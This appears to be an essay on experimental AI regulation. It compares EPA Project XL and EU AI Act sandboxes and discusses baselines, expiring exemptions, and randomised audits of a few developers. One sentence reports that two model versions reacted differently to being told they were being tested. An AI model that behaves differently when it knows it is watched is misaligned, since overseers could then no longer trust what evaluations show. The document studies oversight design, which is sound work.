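3M and the EPA never agreed on what "superior" meant, and AI regulators have the same problem with "safe". *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026) proposes a way for regulators to learn from applying the EU's AI Act. According to the paper, researchers have many metrics for properties such as bias and robustness but do not agree on what score is good enough. An engineer asked to assess robustness will choose a benchmark and a number, while a lawyer reading the same article of the act will think about obligations and the state of the art, and neither can easily tell whether the other's answer is adequate.

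The cost of negotiating is a smaller problem. Even if a large developer had to negotiate, the roughly $350,000 that a company spent on an early Project XL agreement would be less than 0.07 per cent of annual revenue for any developer that California's main duties cover. The cost still matters to a start-up that wants to enter a sandbox in Utah or the EU, and even a rich developer would mind a long delay, as Intel did.

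The EU's sandboxes can protect companies from fines under the AI Act, but *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies fear penalties under other laws, such as the EU's rules on medical devices. Companies in Project XL had a similar worry about citizen suits.

Evidence on AI oversight is likely to be at least as weak as the EPA's. California's law applied to every large developer from the same day, which is fair but leaves no similar developers outside the law for comparison. Before-and-after comparisons won't solve this problem, because the models change so much from year to year.

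Extending a successful idea to other firms should be easier for an AI regulator in one respect, because it could write a single rule for a handful of companies, whereas the EPA had to apply lessons from one pulp mill to a whole industry. But Buscemi and colleagues warn that a robustness result for a chatbot in financial services may reveal little about a diagnostic tool in a hospital. The result may not hold for the next version of the same model either, since Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted very differently to being told about a test. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues add that evidence from one firm is too weak to change the law by itself, so somebody has to combine results from many firms. They want developers to use common technical test environments so that the results are comparable.

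### Where the comparison with factories breaks down

A regulator that oversees only a few frontier developers can get to know all of them and require each to report the same data, which the EPA could not do with Performance Track's thousands of potential members. But each developer also has more influence over the result of an experiment, and would know that its own figures might decide the rule. Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011), in *Randomizing Law*, note that a business in a legal experiment may change its behaviour or report misleading data to sway the eventual policy. They consider this less likely when many businesses take part, because each has only a small effect.

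Project XL also depended on having many existing rules. The EPA could offer relief from them, use them to estimate a baseline and return a plant to them if the project failed. Few binding rules yet specify how safe a frontier model must be, so a regulator has little to waive and no ordinary standard to return a developer to. Medicine is an exception, which is why Utah had rules it could waive for Doctronic.

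The "policy sandbox" suggested in *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) fits this situation better. It is a trial of stricter oversight, with requirements that the regulator can adjust as it learns. The trial would test whether a new duty works before the regulator applies it widely. But few companies would volunteer, so the regulator would need legal power to make them take part.

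Speed is another difference. Cohen and colleagues cite a GAO study in which 16 federal rules took an average of about four years to complete. If METR's measure of AI capability kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double 13 times in four years.

The EU's AI Act nearly became obsolete before it was law. *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) recounts that the April 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as education or policing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and could serve almost any purpose, so the European Parliament added a chapter that regulates general-purpose models by their capability. Schrepel argues that the redesign was possible only because the EU had not yet adopted the act.

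The possible harms differ too. If Intel had exceeded its caps, the people most at risk would have lived near the plant, and regulators could have made the company cut its emissions. But an AI agent can break into a computer on another continent, and nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights. The contrast isn't absolute, because some pollution lasts for decades and some AI mistakes are easy to correct. Still, a regulator should confine experiments to uses where it can limit the damage and stop the experiment in time.

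One way to limit the damage is to control how fast a product spreads. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology whose maker learns about its effects both by expanding it and by waiting. They show that a cap on its growth rate, adjusted over time, gives the regulator the best worst-case result, whatever the learning process. Suppose a developer has 10,000 customers for a new agent and may at most double that number each quarter. If a serious fault emerges after six months, it affects up to 40,000 customers instead of millions. A cap suits faults whose harm grows with use, but it does little to stop a single customer from building a weapon with the product.

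### What should the parties settle before they bargain?

The regulator should publish the baseline before it discusses terms with any company. 3M and the EPA were still arguing about the baseline when their talks collapsed. Early publication would also let outsiders object before the parties had spent months negotiating.

With AI, it makes more sense for an agreement to fix the method of measuring the baseline than to fix the baseline figure. Suppose an agreement requires that attacks succeed against a new model no more than half as often as against last year's model. In January, testers break last year's model in 4 per cent of attempts. By July they have learned better techniques and break it in 10 per cent of attempts, and the new model in 4 per cent. The new model passes if both models are compared using the July results, but it would fail if it were compared with the old model's January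 figure.

A baseline that shifts as attackers improve can become too lenient. If testers could break the old model in 60 per cent of attempts, a new model that they could break in 30 per cent would pass. The agreement therefore also needs an enforceable floor, a minimum that applies however badly the old model does. Without one, the public would bear the whole risk of a badly chosen baseline. In Project XL, statutes that the EPA could not waive played a similar role. Companies may treat a floor as a target, and Buscemi and colleagues warn against standardising tests too early. Those are good reasons to set the first floors modestly and revise them often.

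Developers should be able to propose metrics, since they know which tests have stopped working, but someone else should choose among the proposals and take the measurements. *Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation* (Greenstone, 2009) recommends that independent researchers evaluate new regulations, because people who run a programme find it hard to conclude that it has failed. Companies' forecasts can be just as unreliable. In the 1970s American carmakers predicted that catalytic converters and unleaded petrol would cut fuel economy by as much as 20 per cent, but fuel economy in the first models with converters was on average 13.5 per cent better.

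Independent measurement needs skilled staff, whom regulators may struggle to hire. It also loses much of its value if the developer picks and pays the evaluator. Greenstone also proposed publishing the data so that others could check the analysis. That would often be unwise for tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking, because the results might help an attacker. A second evaluator could check those results confidentially.

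Each side should also record the hours and money it spends so that the regulator can compare agreements with ordinary rule-making, which the EPA could not do. For example, if each AI agreement took 2,000 hours of officials' time and a general rule took 30,000, fifteen agreements would take as much of their time as the rule. Officials can record their own hours and spending accurately even if companies exaggerate theirs.

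### When should an exemption end?

In *Experimental Rules*, Gubler (2014) recommends that regulators design rules to expire automatically and to produce data while they last. Romano, a law professor at Yale, makes a similar case for financial regulation, arguing that expiry dates and experiments help governments measure and correct their mistakes. Temporary rules could also make political compromise easier, according to an article in Lawfare, because both sides fight harder over technology policy when they expect a decision to last a lifetime.

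But temporary measures often become permanent. The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* argues that interest groups form around an experiment faster than evidence accumulates. Each group publicises the results that support its position, and the evaluation becomes another round of bargaining. Its example is the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, a scheme run by the US communications regulator.

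If the regulator makes no decision, exemptions should expire and safety requirements should stay in force. Greenstone proposed an independent board that would review every regulation by a set date, and a regulation would lapse if the board missed its deadline. That default works well for an exemption, because the company returns to the ordinary rules. It would be dangerous for a safety requirement, because a developer that disliked the requirement could benefit from delaying the review.

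A short trial can also give a misleading result. Abramowicz and colleagues describe experiments in which electricity cost more at busy times. Critics objected that customers in longer trials would have bought appliances that helped them shift their use. An AI developer might likewise refuse to build an expensive monitoring system for a rule that will expire in a year. A longer trial would reduce this problem, but the models at the end would differ more from those at the start.

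Expiry alone would not have solved the EPA's problem, which was that successful ideas stayed at one plant. The regulator should also have to decide, by a fixed date, whether to extend each exemption to similar firms or end it. Greenstone wanted successful small-scale regulations to expand automatically. Abramowicz and colleagues suggest that legislators who disagree about the facts could write the consequences of a trial into law beforehand, much like a bet.

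The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, has recommended planned review since at least 1995. But *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) found little research on how often agencies do it or how well it works.

Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, offer one explanation for the slow progress. They distinguish three goals: checking whether a rule is still relevant, improving it, and learning lessons for other rules. In a working paper with the same title, Wiener and Bennear (2019) argue that the usual practice of having an agency review one of its own rules suits only some of these goals, notably making that rule cheaper. Learning across many rules requires somebody to compare them. For AI, one body should therefore review all the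 exemptions together, instead of leaving each to the office that granted it.

An Australian trial shows how a comparison can feed into general policy. According to The Policymaker's *Driving regulatory reform*, the environmental regulator in New South Wales worked with 16 councils to test four ways of discouraging smokers from dropping cigarette ends. All four reduced littering, and the most effective was giving smokers clean areas that they felt responsible for. The regulator used the results in its guidelines for the state, which is further than the US EPA usually got with its experiments. An AI trial would be harder, because cigarette ends are easy to count and don't change every few months.

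A duty to extend good ideas has two drawbacks. First, Schrepel warns that rules which change too freely threaten legal certainty and could allow arbitrary enforcement. The regulator could reduce that danger by naming the evidence that would trigger a change and the procedure for making it. Second, a company may not want to pay for an experiment if its rivals will get the benefit free, as Blackman and Boyd predicted with their model of competing firms. The regulator could give the first company a head start of a few months, which is worth a lot in AI, and still open the rule to everyone later.

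### Could a regulator experiment on six developers?

The most reliable way to learn what a rule does is to apply it to randomly chosen firms and compare them with the rest. Abramowicz and colleagues explain that, if the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them similar in every respect, including ones that researchers can't measure. This would remove the bias of studying volunteers. Bennear and Coglianese agree that random assignment is the best approach, but they found that true experiments were rare or nonexistent in environmental policy.

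Random assignment doesn't work well with very few firms. Abramowicz and colleagues retell an example from the statistician Ronald Fisher that helps show why. A woman claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. Fisher proposed giving her eight cups in random order, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone who was guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right. With six cups, three of each kind, there are only 20 ways, so the chance rises to 1 in 20.

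Suppose a regulator randomly chooses three of six AI developers for surprise audits, then counts each company's serious incidents over a year. The strongest possible evidence for the audits would be the three audited companies having the three lowest counts. Even if the audits had no effect, the regulator would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking those three companies. Statisticians call this chance the p-value, and many require it to be below 0.05 to consider a result convincing. In this experiment, the lowest possible p-value is exactly 0.05. If the audited companies instead had the lowest, second-lowest and fourth-lowest counts, the p-value would be 0.10.

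Counting incidents for longer would not lower that minimum p-value, because it depends on the number of ways to divide the companies. The calculation tests only whether audits reduce incidents. If the regulator also tested whether audits increase them, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.10.

Pairing similar companies, which Abramowicz and colleagues generally recommend, would worsen the problem because three pairs with one audited company in each allow only eight ways to assign the audits. The table compares several designs.

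| Design | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Six developers in three matched pairs | 8 | 0.125 |
| Six developers, three audited | 20 | 0.05 |
| Eight developers, four audited | 70 | 0.014 |
| Six developers, starting one a month in random order | 720 | 0.0014 |
| Six developers, each audited in two random quarters out of four | 46,656 | 0.00002 |
| Forty deployments, 20 with an extra safeguard | about 138 billion | almost zero |

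Abramowicz and colleagues point out that the 0.05 threshold is arbitrary and that policymakers needn't adopt it. A regulator might reasonably continue a cheap, harmless audit on weaker evidence. But a trial that can reach 0.05 only if every audited company does better than every unaudited one will usually miss a moderate benefit.

Companies also affect one another. If strict rules slow down three developers, customers may move to the other three, and the difference in incidents may partly reflect which group has more customers. Abramowicz and colleagues suggest assigning rules by industry instead of by firm when competition causes this problem. That isn't possible here because all six developers are in the same industry.

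### What could it randomise instead?

Varying the timing of audits is the most promising choice if the regulator wants to learn about developers. Each developer could start audits in a randomly chosen month, or have them in some quarters and not others. In a draft recommendation, ACUS (2017) described this kind of study, which observes the same subjects repeatedly while a rule changes. Because some developers would have audits while others did not, the regulator would be less likely to mistake a general improvement in AI models for an effect of the audits.

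The main weakness of switching audits on and off is that their effects can last. A company that repairs its record-keeping for a spring audit will probably still have better records in summer, so comparing the two periods would understate the audits' benefit. Introducing audits at one company after another avoids having to switch them off, but leaves less time to observe the companies that start last. We would learn little from either design about a developer outside the experiment with different habits.

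An experiment could include more deployments than developers. A developer might supply the same agent to 40 hospitals, and the regulator could randomly choose 20 where a person must approve certain actions. Both groups would use the same model, so differences between developers would not affect the comparison. If one arrangement looked better, the regulator could gradually move more hospitals to it, as Google's advertising software gradually shows an advert more often when it attracts more clicks than another.

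The safeguard given to one group must have little effect on the other. Abramowicz and colleagues cite studies of deworming drugs that underestimated the benefit because treating people also protected their untreated neighbours. If hackers switched from protected hospitals to unprotected ones, the test would instead exaggerate the safeguard's benefit. The regulator would learn how well a safeguard works for one model in one setting, and would have to repeat the test for other models and settings.

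Random audits would be useful even without a comparison group. Bennear and Coglianese list random selection among the ways agencies can already choose which firms to inspect. Suppose developers submit 200 incident reports in a year, and the regulator checks 40 at random and finds serious errors in six. It can estimate that 15 per cent of all reports contain such errors, give or take about 10 percentage points. If it had checked only reports that looked suspicious, it could not have estimated the overall rate.

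Where a lottery is unacceptable, a regulator can instead apply a rule to everything that scores above a cutoff. Greenstone describes a study of the EPA's programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. The agency scored 690 sites for danger and made the 400 or so that scored above 28.5 eligible for cleanup. Researchers compared house prices near sites just above and just below the cutoff, since those sites were otherwise similar. This method could work for hundreds of AI deployments that a regulator had ranked by risk, but not for California's $500 million revenue threshold, because too few AI companies are close to it.

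None of these designs can measure very rare disasters directly. If each deployment had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one in a given year, there would almost certainly be none in a trial with 40 deployments. Researchers would have to count something more common, such as blocked attempts to misuse a system. Bennear and Coglianese describe how environmental researchers measure toxic emissions when they can't measure the resulting illness. Such a substitute is useful only if it rises and falls with the risk of disaster, and nobody has yet established that for most AI tests.

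### Is it fair to experiment with rules?

Abramowicz and colleagues argue that experiments with laws don't require consent the way medical experiments do. Doctors need a patient's consent because the treatment affects the patient's body. But a government can impose a new speed limit on everybody without asking each driver, so it violates no additional right by imposing the limit on randomly selected roads. An objection based on Immanuel Kant's philosophy is that a government must not use people merely as a means of gathering information. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that many ordinary laws exist partly to produce information, and that a badly designed policy can put people at risk without teaching anyone anything.

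They also show that a strict consent rule favours existing policy. Many drivers would volunteer to test a higher speed limit, but few would volunteer for a lower one. AI developers would similarly volunteer more readily for lighter reporting than for surprise audits. A regulator that relied on volunteers would mostly test ways to relax its rules, as the EPA did in Project XL.

That argument is convincing for the companies but less so for everyone else. A developer can lobby the regulator or challenge it in court, but a patient whose hospital is in the group without the extra safeguard may not know that the experiment exists. Greenstone proposed a code of ethics for regulatory experiments and a board to enforce it, modelled on the boards that review university research. Such a board could insist that both groups meet the safety floor, so that the trial tests an added protection without removing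 any. It could also stop a trial early once the answer is clear, as US health officials did when a study in Africa found that circumcision reduced HIV infections.

Treating similar companies differently may also be unfair. A lottery at least gives each company the same chance and prevents officials from favouring one. Phasing in the duty company by company, in random order, is fairer still because all of them eventually face it.

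US law probably allows such experiments, but the question isn't settled. In one leading case, a federal appeals court held that equal protection doesn't require a state to act statewide or not at all. *Rigorous Policy Pilots* concludes from later practice that courts are likely to uphold even randomised trials. But Manzer (2021), in *The D.C. Circuit Has Struck Again*, examines a court defeat for the Securities and Exchange Commission over its power to make experimental rules. An AI regulator would be on safer legal ground if Congress expressly authorised it to vary companies' duties for a limited time. Project XL and the FDA's software pilot both lacked that kind of specific authority.
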